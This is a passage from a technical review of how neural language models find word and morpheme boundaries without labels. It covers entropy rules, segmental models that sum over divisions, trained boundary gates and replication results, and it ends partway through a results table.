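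For each language, Goriely and Buttery reported the boundary F1 of the best of the 12 combinations. Picking the best one requires gold boundaries, so this is a mild form of supervision. They did the same for untrained models, which makes the comparison fair, and the trained models scored significantly higher in all 31 languages. Training on more than about 180,000 words improved scores only a little further.

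The untrained scores varied widely, from 0.20 in Quechua to 0.55 in Cantonese. Word length explains most of this variation. Quechua words average 6.2 phonemes in these transcripts, and Cantonese words only 2.4. A program that marks boundaries at random at the correct rate would score about 0.16 in Quechua and 0.42 in Cantonese by the guessing formula, and one that marks every position would score 0.28 and 0.59. The untrained models' scores fall between these values in both languages. An F1 of 0.55 would therefore be well above the guessing scores in Quechua, but no better than an untrained model in Cantonese.

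The most useful cue was the probability that the utterance is about to end, which was the best cue in 17 of the 31 languages for the smallest models and in 12 of 17 for the next size up. It works because an utterance can end only where a word ends, so a model that has learned how utterances end has also learned how words end. The models therefore got some help from the utterance boundaries in their training data, much as Hahn and Baroni's networks could from punctuation. The transcripts also made the task easier than segmenting real speech, because the conversion from text removed variation such as accents.

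### Entropy patching in the Byte Latent Transformer

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, used prediction difficulty to decide where to run a large model. In their example, the model answers "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but the rest of "Mozart" is easy after the "M". It therefore makes sense to run the large model just before the "M" and leave the other letters to a small decoder.

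The chunks, which Pagnoni and colleagues call patches, come from a separate model:

1. They train a small byte-level language model, with 100 million parameters and a view of the last 512 bytes, on the same kind of data as the main model.
2. As they load text for the main model, the small model computes the entropy of each next byte.
3. A threshold rule or a rise rule turns these entropies into boundaries. The researchers set its cut-off to give the average chunk length they want, such as 4.5, 6 or 8 bytes.
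4. The main model, which has up to 8 billion parameters, trains on the text with these boundaries already in place.

In a model that learns its boundaries end to end, errors in predicting the next byte also train the boundary detector, so training can move a boundary if that helps the backbone. In the Byte Latent Transformer, the main model's errors don't train the small model, so the boundaries depend only on the small model's uncertainty and a cut-off that people chose. Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.1 after training, which produced more chunks and better benchmark results but required more computation. If these boundaries match words, that is evidence about the statistics of text, not about what the main model has learned.

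At 8 billion parameters and equal training computation, the entropy version scored higher than a version that cut at spaces, averaging 61.1 against 58.0 on seven benchmarks. But the entropy version's chunks were shorter, at 4.5 bytes against 6.1, so it ran its backbone more often on the same text. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference to better-placed boundaries.

Other researchers have also used entropy from an outside model to find boundaries. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) cuts Chinese text where GPT-2's next-character entropy reaches a local peak. Nawrot and colleagues trained one variant of their boundary detector to place boundaries at such entropy spikes.

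### Where difficulty and word boundaries diverge

Uncertainty often stays high after the first letter of a word, so a threshold rule can put boundaries inside the word. In Goriely, Salhan and colleagues' example, such a rule divides "unstable" into u|n|s|table. A rule based on rises in surprisal gives un|stabl|e, which finds the prefix but cuts off the final "e". The model is almost certain of every letter by that point, so even a tiny increase in surprisal from "l" to "e" triggers the rule. Goriely, Salhan and colleagues fixed this by also joining letters whose surprisal is below a low threshold.

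They then tested whether vocabularies built this way match morphemes, using gold-standard divisions of English words. With 16,000 pieces, the threshold rule had an F1 score of 0.899, the rise rule 0.885, and byte-pair encoding 0.694. Byte-pair encoding's score rose to 0.834 when it split words the way the new tokenizers do, by repeatedly taking the longest piece that fits. About 70% of the apparent advantage therefore came from the splitting method rather than from surprisal.

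Uncertainty also rises where one morpheme meets another. Nawrot and colleagues found that most entropy spikes in English fall at spaces, but some come after morphemes such as "great" and "measure". Hahn and Baroni's German unit divided "Hauptaufgabe" ("main task") into haupt|auf|gabe, which is correct for morphemes but counts as two errors against word boundaries. Of the 30 strings of three or more letters that the unit most often split off wrongly, 20 were prefixes, suffixes or parts of compounds, although some of the suffixes were slightly wrong, such as "-chaft" instead of "-schaft".

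Other errors can't be justified this way. The German unit often split "sie" ("she") from "sieben" ("seven"), and the English unit put a boundary after "But" in the surname "Buttrich". These errors have the same cause as the false boundary in "ninasoma". The letters so far form a common word, and the network has no access to the letters that follow.

Word boundaries can be missed in fixed phrases, where one word makes the next easy to predict. Of the 30 boundaries that the German unit most often missed, 24 were inside common sequences such as "bis zu" ("up to"), and three were inside the names of cities such as Los Angeles. The Byte Latent Transformer splits "George R.R. Martin" into a single "G" and one chunk that runs to the end of the name, across two spaces. Pagnoni and colleagues found that chunks also grew longer in multiple-choice questions, because the small model had already processed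 much of the same wording. They therefore cleared the earlier text from its context at each new line. Without a fix like this, the same word can get different boundaries because it has appeared before.

No single surprisal threshold can find every word start without also cutting inside words. Wang and colleagues found that only 7.4% of bytes had more than 4 bits of surprisal in their plain byte-level model. If English text averages one word per six bytes, about 17% of bytes begin a word. A 4-bit threshold would therefore miss more than half of the word starts, even if every byte it marked began a word. A lower threshold would find more of them but would also add cuts inside words.

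Prediction difficulty also matches the pieces that byte-pair encoding builds from frequency alone. In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level models and compared their next-byte entropy with these pieces. In the models that read from left to right, entropy lines up with the boundaries between pieces, because the rest of a piece is easier to predict after its first few bytes. Some of this match arises because many pieces begin at the start of a word, but neither the tokenizer nor the model needed any information about grammar to produce it.

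Wang and colleagues' measurements also suggest that this pattern doesn't depend on a boundary detector. In their plain model, which has none, 57% of bytes had a surprisal below 0.1 bits. The figure was 59% in the Byte Latent Transformer and 56% in H-Net, which learns its own boundaries. About 7% of bytes in all three models had a surprisal above 4 bits.

A detector that learns to cut before bytes that are hard to predict will therefore find many word boundaries, whether or not the model uses words in any other way. To show that a learned detector does more than track prediction difficulty, researchers would have to compare it with an entropy rule that uses a separate model and places the same number of boundaries in the same text.

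## Models that sum over every possible segmentation

The surprisal and entropy rules divide text using a model already trained to predict it, so the boundaries play no part in the model's training. A segmental language model instead divides text as part of predicting it. It treats a text as a series of pieces and gives each piece a probability. The training text doesn't mark the correct division, so the model adds up the probabilities of all possible divisions.

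### The sum and its recurrence

A text of n letters has n − 1 gaps between letters, and each gap either has a boundary or doesn't, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to divide it. Kawakami, Dyer and Blunsom (2018), in *Learning to Discover, Ground and Use Words with Segmental Neural Language Models*, give the example "anapple", which has 64 divisions, including an|apple and a|nap|ple. The probability of one division is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, and the probability of the text is the sum over all divisions:

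P(text) = Σ over divisions of P(piece 1) × P(piece 2 | letters before it) × P(piece 3 | letters before it) × …

A sentence has far too many divisions to list. The models avoid this by assuming that the probability of a piece depends on the letters before it but not on where the earlier boundaries are. A program can then add up all the ways of reaching a given letter once and reuse the total. Let α(t) be the total probability of the first t letters, over all divisions with a boundary after letter t, and let L be the length of the longest permitted piece. Then α(0) = 1 and

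α(t) = Σ α(j) × P(letters j + 1 to t | letters 1 to j)

where j runs from t − L (or 0, if that is larger) to t − 1. The value of α at the last letter is the probability of the whole text. For 120 letters and a cap of five letters per piece, the program has to score only about 600 pieces.

For example, take the string "aman", which could be "a man" or "am an", with a cap of three letters. These are invented probabilities for each possible next piece:

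| Letters already read | Possible next pieces |
|---|---|
| none | a 0.1, am 0.02, ama 0.001 |
| a | m 0.01, ma 0.01, man 0.04 |
| am | a 0.1, an 0.1 |
| ama | n 0.01 |

The recurrence gives:

- α(1) = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
- α(2) = 1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.021
- α(3) = 1 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.021 × 0.1 = 0.0041
- α(4) = 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.021 × 0.1 + 0.0041 × 0.01 = 0.006141

The string therefore has a surprisal of 7.3 bits, or 1.8 bits per letter.

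To find the best division, the program runs the same steps but keeps only the largest term at each letter instead of the sum, and records which piece produced it. The best probability is 0.1 for "a", 0.02 for "am" (as one piece) and 0.002 for "ama" (as am|a). For the full string, a|man gets 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 and am|an gets 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so the best division is a|man. It accounts for 65% of the total probability, and am|an for 33%.

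After two letters, the best division was the single piece "am", but the later letters made a different division better. A rule that cuts text as it reads can't revise its earlier choices, which is one reason Hahn and Baroni's network put a boundary after "But" in "Buttrich". A segmental model can use the rest of the word, but only when the whole text is available.

The sum also makes the model easy to train. A small change in the probability of any piece produces a small change in the total, so ordinary gradient training works without having to decide where each boundary goes. Suppose training doubles the probability of "man" after "a" to 0.08. The total rises to 0.010141, and the share of a|man rises from 65% to 79%. Training the model to predict the text better can therefore also make one division more probable than the others.

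### Spelling a piece or choosing it from a list

Kawakami and colleagues compute the probability of a piece in two ways and mix the results. One part of the model spells the piece letter by letter and then predicts an end-of-piece symbol. The other chooses the whole piece in one step from a lexicon, a stored list of strings that are frequent in the training text. A weight g, which the model computes from the preceding letters, sets the balance:

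P(piece) = g × P(spelling) + (1 − g) × P(lexicon)

In the example, the probability of spelling "man" after "a" might be 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 for the letters times 0.5 for the end symbol, or 0.01. If the lexicon gives "man" a probability of 0.13 and g is 0.75, the mixture is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.04, as in the table. The spelling part can produce any string, including names the model has never seen, while the lexicon raises the probability of frequent strings.

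The lexicon creates a problem. If it contained every string in the training text, the model could produce each training sentence as a single piece, which would fit the training text perfectly and predict new text badly. A cap on piece length prevents this. Kawakami and colleagues used a cap of 10 characters for English and 5 for Chinese, and also added a length penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ × expected value of Σ (piece length)^β

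The expectation weights each division by its share of the total probability. With β = 2, the penalty is 1² + 3² = 10 for a|man and 2² + 2² = 8 for am|an, so it favours shorter pieces. Compression targets usually favour longer ones.

Kawakami and colleagues tested both devices on transcripts of speech to young children, written as phonemes without word boundaries. With neither device, the model only summed over divisions and found 35% of the words. Adding just the lexicon raised this to 37%, adding just the penalty raised it to 43%, and adding both raised it to 78%.

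The cap also has a direct effect on the kind of errors a model makes. Sun and Deng (2018), in *Unsupervised Neural Word Segmentation for Chinese via Segmental Language Modeling*, trained models with caps of two, three and four characters and counted their errors on a corpus from Peking University:

| Cap | Boundaries wrongly added | Boundaries missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 characters | 7,866 | 3,855 |
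| 3 characters | 4,803 | 7,518 |
| 4 characters | 3,519 | 8,851 |

Sun and Deng describe the cap as prior knowledge about Chinese, where most words have one or two characters. Word F1 (unit F1 for words) hardly changed (0.802, 0.798 and 0.792), because the two kinds of error offset each other.

### Finding words in text without spaces

Sun and Deng describe their segmental model as the first neural model for dividing Chinese text into words without labels. Its best word F1 scores on four standard datasets were between 0.794 and 0.805. An older rule, which uses changes in the entropy of the next character, had scored 0.800 and 0.813 on two of the datasets and about 0.77 on the others. The segmental model was therefore not clearly better than a rule based on prediction difficulty, although the rule's scores come from different portions of the data.

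Sun and Deng also helped the model by replacing punctuation, numbers and English letters with special marks and dividing only the text between punctuation marks. They started from character vectors trained on a much larger corpus and included the unlabelled test text in the training data. Kawakami and colleagues say that Sun and Deng also used gold divisions during training and to choose the model's settings, although Sun and Deng call it fully unsupervised.

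When Sun and Deng also trained the four-character model on 1,024 labelled sentences, its scores rose from about 0.79 to between 0.842 and 0.875. A model can't learn many new words from so few sentences, but it can learn an annotator's conventions, such as whether to separate a grammatical particle from the verb before it. Sun and Deng cite an estimate that different Chinese annotation guidelines agree at an F1 of only about 0.85, which they treat as a ceiling for unsupervised models.

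Kawakami and colleagues chose every setting by how well the model predicted held-out text, without using gold boundaries. They compared it with a surprisal rule and with two Bayesian models, which look for a set of short words that makes the text probable. One Bayesian model treats words as independent, and the other predicts each word from the one before. These are the word F1 scores:

| Method | English speech to children | English Penn Treebank | Chinese Treebank | Peking University |
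|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal rule | 0.417 | 0.312 | 0.317 | 0.287 |
| Bayesian, independent words | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.536 |
| Bayesian, word pairs | 0.573 | 0.401 | 0.675 | 0.669 |
| Segmental model | 0.735 | 0.569 | 0.798 | 0.731 |

The segmental model was best on all four. It also predicted the text better than a character-level network. On the Penn Treebank, for example, it scored 1.56 bits per character, against 1.65 for the character-level network. Some of its errors were splits at morpheme boundaries, as in go|ing.

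Choosing settings for prediction put the Bayesian models at a disadvantage. On the phoneme transcripts, the word-pair model scored 0.723 in earlier work, where researchers picked the settings by judgement, but 0.569 when Kawakami and colleagues chose them for prediction. Another older model fell from 0.715 to 0.115 when its settings were chosen for prediction instead of segmentation. Better prediction therefore doesn't guarantee better word boundaries, even within one family of models.

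Downey, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Masked Segmental Language Model for Unsupervised Natural Language Segmentation*, measured the same effect in segmental models. They compared a recurrent model, which reads from left to right, with a masked model that predicts each piece from the text on both sides. They tried six learning rates for each, and selected the best version either by its prediction of held-out text or by its agreement with gold boundaries. These are the average word F1 scores over five runs:

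| Model | Chinese, chosen by prediction | Chinese, chosen by gold boundaries | English, chosen by prediction | English, chosen by gold boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.594 | 0.612 | 0.757 | 0.774 |
| Masked | 0.629 | 0.723 | 0.693 | 0.711 |

In Downey and colleagues' comparison, the masked model did better than the recurrent one in Chinese and worse in English. Using gold boundaries only to select a version raised the masked model's Chinese score by 0.094, more than the difference between the two models when both were selected by prediction. Seeing the text on both sides doesn't explain the masked model's advantage in Chinese, because a version that saw only the earlier text had almost the same Chinese scores, 0.629 and 0.722.

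Downey and colleagues also report precision and recall for individual boundaries. In English, the recurrent model had a precision of 0.861 and a recall of 0.955, which gives a boundary F1 of 0.91. Words in this corpus average 4.44 letters, so marking a boundary at every position would score 0.37. In Chinese, the model's boundary F1 was 0.89, but marking every position would score 0.77 because words average 1.59 characters. The model closed about 85% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score in English, and about half of it in Chinese.

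The English errors include be|fore, any|one, as|best|os and question|able. The cut in "questionable" is a correct morpheme boundary that the word-level gold standard counts as wrong. But "best" is not a morpheme of "asbestos", and the model probably separated it because it is a common word elsewhere.

### Finding morphemes inside words

*Subword Segmental Language Modelling for Nguni Languages* (Meyer and Buys, 2022) adapted the method to look for units smaller than words. Its models receive the spaces and punctuation, and no segment can cross a word boundary, so they can't show whether a model discovers words. They do test whether it finds morphemes.

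The four Nguni languages of South Africa suit this test because they build long words from many short morphemes. In isiXhosa, for example, "sesihambe" ("we are gone") consists of se|si|hamb|e. The segmental model divided this word correctly, while byte-pair encoding produced sesi|ha|mbe. These are the boundary F1 scores on about 3,500 words of annotated text per language:

| Method | isiXhosa | isiZulu | isiNdebele | Siswati |
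|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Unigram tokenizer | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Morfessor | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Entropy rule | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Segmental model, running text | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Segmental model, single words | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The unigram tokenizer picks the most probable division, giving each piece the same probability in every context. The entropy rule cuts words where a separate character-level Transformer's prediction of the next letter is unusually uncertain. Meyer and Buys tried three such rules and reported the one that matched the gold boundaries best overall, which gave the entropy method a small advantage.

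The model trained on running text did worse than the entropy rule in all four languages, although the difference in isiZulu was less than 0.01. It cut words far too often. In isiXhosa, its pieces averaged 1.43 letters, while morphemes averaged 2.93. It found 81% of the morpheme boundaries, but only 31% of its cuts were correct, which gives an F1 of 0.45. If the test words average about eight letters, roughly a quarter of the positions inside them are morpheme boundaries, and cutting at every position would score about 0.40, not much worse than the model.

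The same method worked much better when Meyer and Buys trained it on single words without surrounding text. These models had the highest F1 in every language, 0.04 to 0.09 above the entropy rule. Meyer and Buys suggest that learning to predict running text interferes with learning morphemes. The models' settings also differed, since Meyer and Buys picked the cap and lexicon size for each model by how well it predicted held-out text. For isiXhosa, the cap was 5 letters for running text and 10 for single words. But for isiNdebele, it was 10 for both and the score still rose from 0.50 to 0.58, so a longer cap can't explain the whole improvement.

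The best settings for prediction differed from the best settings for finding morphemes. In isiNdebele, capping segments at 10 letters gave the best predictions, while longer caps tended to improve the morpheme scores because they reduced unnecessary cuts. The segmental models predicted text slightly better than the alternatives, averaging 1.28 bits per character against 1.30 for the best model with byte-pair encoding. Learning the divisions therefore helped prediction a little, but many of the divisions that helped were not between morphemes.

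### How the divisions change during training

*The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages* (Meyer and Buys, 2025) replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer and saved copies of the model throughout training. It compared isiXhosa, English and Setswana, a language related to isiXhosa in which many morphemes are written as separate words. The training texts had 13 million, 10 million and 4 million words, respectively. All three models limited segments to five characters and had a lexicon of 5,000 or 10,000 frequent strings.

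They describe four stages:

1. In the first 20% of training, the divisions change quickly. They start out random and soon match morpheme boundaries much better.
2. Between 20% and 40%, the Setswana divisions settle, but the English and isiXhosa models begin to cut words into smaller pieces. In isiXhosa, this finds more of the morpheme boundaries but also adds more wrong ones.
3. For the rest of the main training, the changes are slower. Setswana ends with 1.66 pieces per word, English with 1.8 and isiXhosa with 3.05.
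4. When the researchers train the models further on a specific task, the pieces get shorter again. The task was to turn database entries into isiXhosa sentences, and the models learned to spell many of the names in them letter by letter.

The isiXhosa word "umntu" ("person") shows the second stage. The model first kept it whole and later divided it as um|ntu, which separates the stem "-ntu". Its segmentation of the English word "assuming" changed from assu|ming to a|ssum|ing, which separates the suffix "-ing" but adds a wrong cut after the "a". The cap did not force that cut, because "assum" has exactly five letters.

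The model's segments thus do not always get closer to morphemes as it trains. In a wider set of languages, Vemula and Krishnamurthy also saw the match change rapidly early in training, then fluctuate before settling at a fixed level. In Tamil, it first improved and then got worse. But *Multilingual unsupervised sequence segmentation transfers to extremely low-resource languages* (2021) reports that a masked segmental model's divisions of Nahuatl and Wixarika, two Indigenous languages of Mexico, improved almost throughout multilingual training.

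Meyer and Buys also found that the model produces slightly more pieces per word than byte-pair encoding, and suggest that its segmentation may be a better compromise between letters and longer pieces. The cap on piece length is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference, because byte-pair encoding can keep long, common words whole.

The newest models in this line come from *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, Meyer's entry to a 2026 competition for models trained on at most 100 million words. SubSegGPT reads from left to right, while SubSegDeBERTa predicts hidden words from the text on both sides and learns to divide those words. Both use the five-character cap.

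Meyer reports that, on English words with gold morphemes, both models matched the boundaries much better than random cuts with the same number of pieces per word, which would score an F1 of about 0.116. But they did worse than Morfessor, which scored 0.429. The random baseline is easy to beat because it doesn't account for the cap. A fairer baseline would choose at random among the divisions the cap allows.

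Meyer also shows how the models divided sentences spoken to children. After training on 1 million words, SubSegDeBERTa divided "sandbox" as s|and|box, and after 10 million as sand|box. It divided "playing" as play|ing from the start. Both words have seven letters, so the cap forced the model to split them but didn't determine where.

SubSegGPT produced playi|ng and jumpi|ng instead, and in other sentences runni|ng and putti|ng. The first piece has exactly five letters in every case, so the model seems to have made it as long as the cap allowed. The cap didn't force these errors, since it also allowed the correct division each time, but a different cap would probably have produced different errors. The cap did make an error unavoidable for "kitchen", which the models divided as ki|tchen and kitch|en. SubSegDeBERTa eventually kept the five-letter word "taxis" whole, as the cap allowed, but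 SubSegGPT divided it as ta|xi|s.

Meyer found that raising the cap above five letters had little effect on benchmark scores, and that lexicon size mattered more. The benchmarks measured language ability, not agreement with morphemes, so we can't infer from them how a higher cap would change the boundaries.

### What comes from the text and what from the design

It isn't clear how much the lexicon helps a model find words. Kawakami and colleagues found both the lexicon and the length penalty essential, but Downey and colleagues tried adding them and saw no improvement. On the same English corpus and with the same cap, Downey and colleagues' recurrent model scored 0.757 without the lexicon or the penalty, while Kawakami and colleagues' model scored 0.569 with both. On the Peking University corpus, Kawakami and colleagues' model did better, scoring 0.731 against 0.594. The two groups used different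 network sizes and training settings, which may matter as much as the lexicon. Still, the English result shows that a segmental model can find most words without a stored list.

Meyer and Buys found that the lexicon consistently improved prediction in the Nguni languages, but that the length penalty didn't help. They point out that the transcripts Kawakami and colleagues used to test the penalty have only about 27,000 words, so a lexicon can cover much of the text. Their own training texts had between 450,000 and 3.4 million words, and their models already made pieces too short.

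A lexicon of frequent strings favours frequent pieces before training begins, though it doesn't contain linguists' knowledge. The unigram tokenizer shows roughly what score frequency alone can achieve. The segmental model for running text scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the tokenizer in three Nguni languages and 0.02 lower in isiXhosa. Most of that model's score could therefore come from frequent strings, but the larger advantage of the single-word models is harder to explain this way.

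Experiments that changed the data but kept the design the same give the best evidence that the text itself shapes the boundaries. Kawakami and colleagues trained their model on image captions without spaces, with and without access to the images. Access to the images raised word F1 from 0.463 to 0.531, with the same lexicon and cap. The model found 4.5% more of the adjectives and 4.1% more of the nouns, but only 0.3% more of the determiners (words like "the"), which images give little information about. The surprisal rule's F1 barely improved, from 0.344 to 0.350, even though the images also helped its network predict the text.

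In a similar comparison, Meyer and Buys (2025) further trained the English and Setswana models on isiXhosa sentences. The models' divisions moved towards morpheme boundaries in isiXhosa and partly away from them in English and Setswana. The cap and the lexicon stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain this change.

None of these experiments was large, because summing over divisions takes a lot of computation. Meyer and Buys report that it makes training about ten times slower than with a fixed tokenizer. On 100 million words, SubSegDeBERTa needed 80 hours of GPU time, compared with 17 for an equivalent model with a tokenizer.

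## Models that decide each boundary with a trained gate

Summing over divisions is slow because a segmental model has to score every permitted piece of the text. A model with a trained boundary detector, or gate, works with only one division at a time. The detector decides at each character whether to place a boundary, and the rest of the model uses that decision. This takes much less computation, but the model no longer has a smooth total that ordinary gradient training can improve.

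### Why a yes-or-no decision blocks training

Gradient training changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the model's surprisal plus any penalties. Suppose the detector computes a score s from the characters so far and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

p = sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

It marks a boundary (b = 1) if p is above 0.5, and otherwise doesn't (b = 0). The effect of the score on the loss L is a product of two slopes:

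dL/ds = dL/db × db/ds

If s is 0.4, then p is 0.60 and b is 1. Changing s by 0.01 in either direction leaves b at 1, so db/ds is 0 and so is the product. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, point out that the slope of such a function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Prediction errors therefore can't correct the detector.

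### The straight-through estimator

One remedy is to apply the threshold when running the model but ignore it when computing gradients. Bengio and colleagues call this the straight-through estimator. Their version sets db/ds to 1. A common variant uses the slope of the sigmoid instead:

db/ds ≈ p × (1 − p)

In this invented example of one training step, b is 1 if the model places a boundary and 0 if it doesn't. The model multiplies some of its vectors by b, so the loss is also defined for values between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss is (b − 0.8)² bits, which gives 0.04 bits with the boundary and 0.64 bits without it.

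1. The score is 0.4, so p is 0.60 and the detector marks a boundary.
2. At b = 1, dL/db is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4.
3. The substitute slope is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so the estimated dL/ds is 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096.
4. With a learning rate of 1, the score falls from 0.4 to 0.304.

The boundary survives this step, but after five such steps the score is below 0 and the boundary disappears. This is a mistake, because the loss rises from 0.04 to 0.64. The slope at b = 1 correctly indicates that b = 0.99 would slightly lower the loss, but the detector can only output 1 or 0. On the next step, the gradient reverses and restores the boundary.

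This kind of error is called bias, and averaging over more text doesn't remove it. *MuProp* (2015) describes the straight-through estimator as biased but low in variance, so its estimates are consistent with each other even when they are wrong. Score-function estimates are unbiased but much noisier.

### The Gumbel-sigmoid

A fixed threshold also gives the model no chance to compare the two options at the same position. The Gumbel-sigmoid adds random noise to the score, so that the detector sometimes marks a boundary and sometimes doesn't. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

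b̃ = sigmoid((s + log(u / (1 − u))) / τ)

where log is the natural logarithm and τ is a setting called the temperature. These are two possible draws for s = 0.4 and τ = 0.5:

| u | Noise added | b̃ | Rounded | Slope of b̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.92 | boundary | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.12 | no boundary | 0.21 |

The value of b̃ is above 0.5 whenever u is above 1 − p, which happens 60% of the time here, so rounding b̃ is the same as tossing a coin weighted by p. The "hard" version runs the model with the rounded value but computes gradients with the slope of b̃, which makes it a straight-through estimator with noise.

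With the loss from the previous example, the first draw lowers the score by 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.06, and the second raises it by 1.6 × 0.21 = 0.34. The score rises on average over many draws, so training now keeps the useful boundary. But the noise doesn't remove the bias in general, and Nawrot and colleagues warn that this bias can lead to poor results.

A low temperature makes b̃ close to 0 or 1, so it matches the rounded decision better, but most draws then have almost no gradient. At τ = 0.1, the slope for u = 0.7 falls from 0.14 to about 0.00004. Some researchers therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *H-Net++* (2025), a model for languages with complex word structure, starts at 5 and reaches 0.1 after about 78,000 steps.

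Another way to keep training smooth is to avoid hard cuts. *Morpheus* (2026), a tokenizer for Turkish, computes the probability that each character belongs to the first segment, the second and so on. If the first two gaps in a word have boundary probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, the third character is in the first segment with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, in the second with 0.74 and in the third with 0.08. Each segment's vector is an average over characters weighted by these probabilities, and gradients can pass through the weights. However, *Morpheus* also trains its detector on boundaries from a teacher, so it isn't unsupervised.

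### The Hierarchical Multiscale RNN

Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016), in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*, built an early character-level model of this kind. It stacks three LSTM layers, and the lower two each have a boundary detector. The first layer reads every character. Each higher layer is meant to receive a summary only when the layer below finishes a segment, so that the three layers might learn to handle characters, words and phrases respectively.

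At each character, a layer performs one of three operations, depending on two detectors:

| This layer's detector at the previous character | Detector of the layer below at this character | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| no boundary | no boundary | Copy: keep the state unchanged |
| no boundary | boundary | Update: combine the old state with the summary from below |
| boundary | either | Flush: discard the old state and start a new segment |

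Suppose the first layer's detector marks the space after "farmers" in "farmers kept", and the second layer's detector marks nothing. The second layer copies its state through the seven letters of "farmers". At the space, it updates its state with the first layer's summary of the word. At the "k", the first layer flushes its memory and starts again with some information from the second layer about the earlier text.

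Chung and colleagues trained the detectors with the straight-through estimator, replacing the threshold with a straight ramp between 0 and 1 in the backward pass. On one dataset, they made the ramp steeper during training to bring it closer to the threshold. On the Penn Treebank, the full model scored 1.24 bits per character, compared with 1.25 without the steepening and 1.29 for an ordinary LSTM. A version that used fractional boundaries scored 1.27, so hard decisions did not harm prediction.

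Unlike most later models, this model has no compression target. Chung and colleagues suggest that the flush operation alone limits the number of boundaries, because each boundary sends new information to the layer above but also erases the current layer's memory. In a passage of 270 characters, the second layer changed its state 56 times and the third 9 times.

Chung and colleagues displayed the boundaries for short passages from two datasets. The first detector tended to mark spaces or the characters just after them, but also marked some positions inside words, as in tele|phone. They suggest that it responds partly to surprise, since many different endings can follow "tele". The second detector produced longer segments, such as "consumers may" and "want to move their telephones a", followed by one starting with "little closer".

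Chung and colleagues call the boundaries of these longer segments reasonable in meaning or grammar, but they match phrases poorly. In a standard analysis, "may" belongs with "want to move" and "a" with "little closer". The first detector's boundaries match words more convincingly, although the text contained spaces and Chung and colleagues did not compute a boundary score. Their passages show that a model trained this way can find spaces, but not how reliably.

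### An attempt to reproduce the boundaries

In *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* (2018), Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues obtained code from the original researchers and tried to repeat the experiments. Their best version of the original design scored 1.27 bits per character on the Penn Treebank. On Text8, a larger dataset from Wikipedia, it scored 1.36 instead of the published 1.29, and an ordinary three-layer LSTM was almost as good at 1.37.

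They then changed parts of the model and recorded how often each detector marked a boundary on the Penn Treebank:

| Model | Bits per character | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, ramp slope 0.5 | 1.27 | 42% | 9% |
| Ramp slope 0.25 | 1.27 | 31% | 21% |
| No information from higher layers | 1.28 | 64% | 28% |
| Simpler output layer | 1.25 | 64% | 31% |
| Ordinary LSTM, simpler output layer | 1.26 | – | – |

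Changing only the slope of the ramp used to compute gradients more than doubled the number of second-level boundaries but did not affect prediction. The ordinary LSTM with the simpler output layer, which has no boundaries, was only 0.01 bits worse than the best model. Kádár and colleagues could not reproduce the displayed boundaries and found no relationship between a model's segmentation and how well it predicted text.

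They judged segmentation from these rates and from pictures, without gold boundaries. The rates limit how well the boundaries can match words. If one position in six is a word boundary, a detector that marks 31% of positions can have a boundary F1 of at most 0.70, even if it finds every one. The maximum is 0.57 at 42% and 0.41 at 64%, so the model with the best predictions could not have matched words well.

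The replication shows that similar models can predict text equally well with very different boundaries, so good prediction is weak evidence that a model has found linguistic units. The replication doesn't prove that the original pictures were unrepresentative, because the code lacked several features described in the paper, such as the schedule for lowering the learning rate, and Kádár and colleagues had to guess some details.

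### Four sources of boundaries in one architecture

Nawrot and colleagues' Dynamic Token Pooling makes it easier to compare kinds of boundaries, because the same Transformer can use boundaries from different sources. It has two layers before the chunks, eight layers that run on the chunks and two layers after them, with about 41 million parameters in total. The model averages the vectors within each chunk. Nawrot and colleagues tested four ways of placing the boundaries:

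- **End to end:** the detector learns from prediction errors through the hard Gumbel-sigmoid, with a temperature of 0.5.
- **Unigram tokenizer:** the detector learns to copy the cuts of a tokenizer that first splits text at spaces.
- **Entropy spikes:** the detector learns to copy positions where the model's next-character entropy is higher than at both of the previous two positions.
- **Spaces:** the model puts a boundary after every space and needs no detector.

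The end-to-end version also needs a compression target, because otherwise the detector can mark every position. For a text of N characters with k boundaries, the penalty is

−log [ C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) ]

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of N. The expression in brackets is the probability of getting k heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The penalty is lowest when k is close to αN, and it grows in both directions.

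These are the results on Wikipedia text in four languages, in bits per character, with the average chunk length in brackets:

| Boundaries | English | Finnish | Hebrew | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chunks | 1.091 | 0.945 | 1.274 | 1.065 |
| Every fourth character | 1.102 (4.0) | 0.961 (4.0) | 1.304 (4.0) | 1.087 (4.0) |
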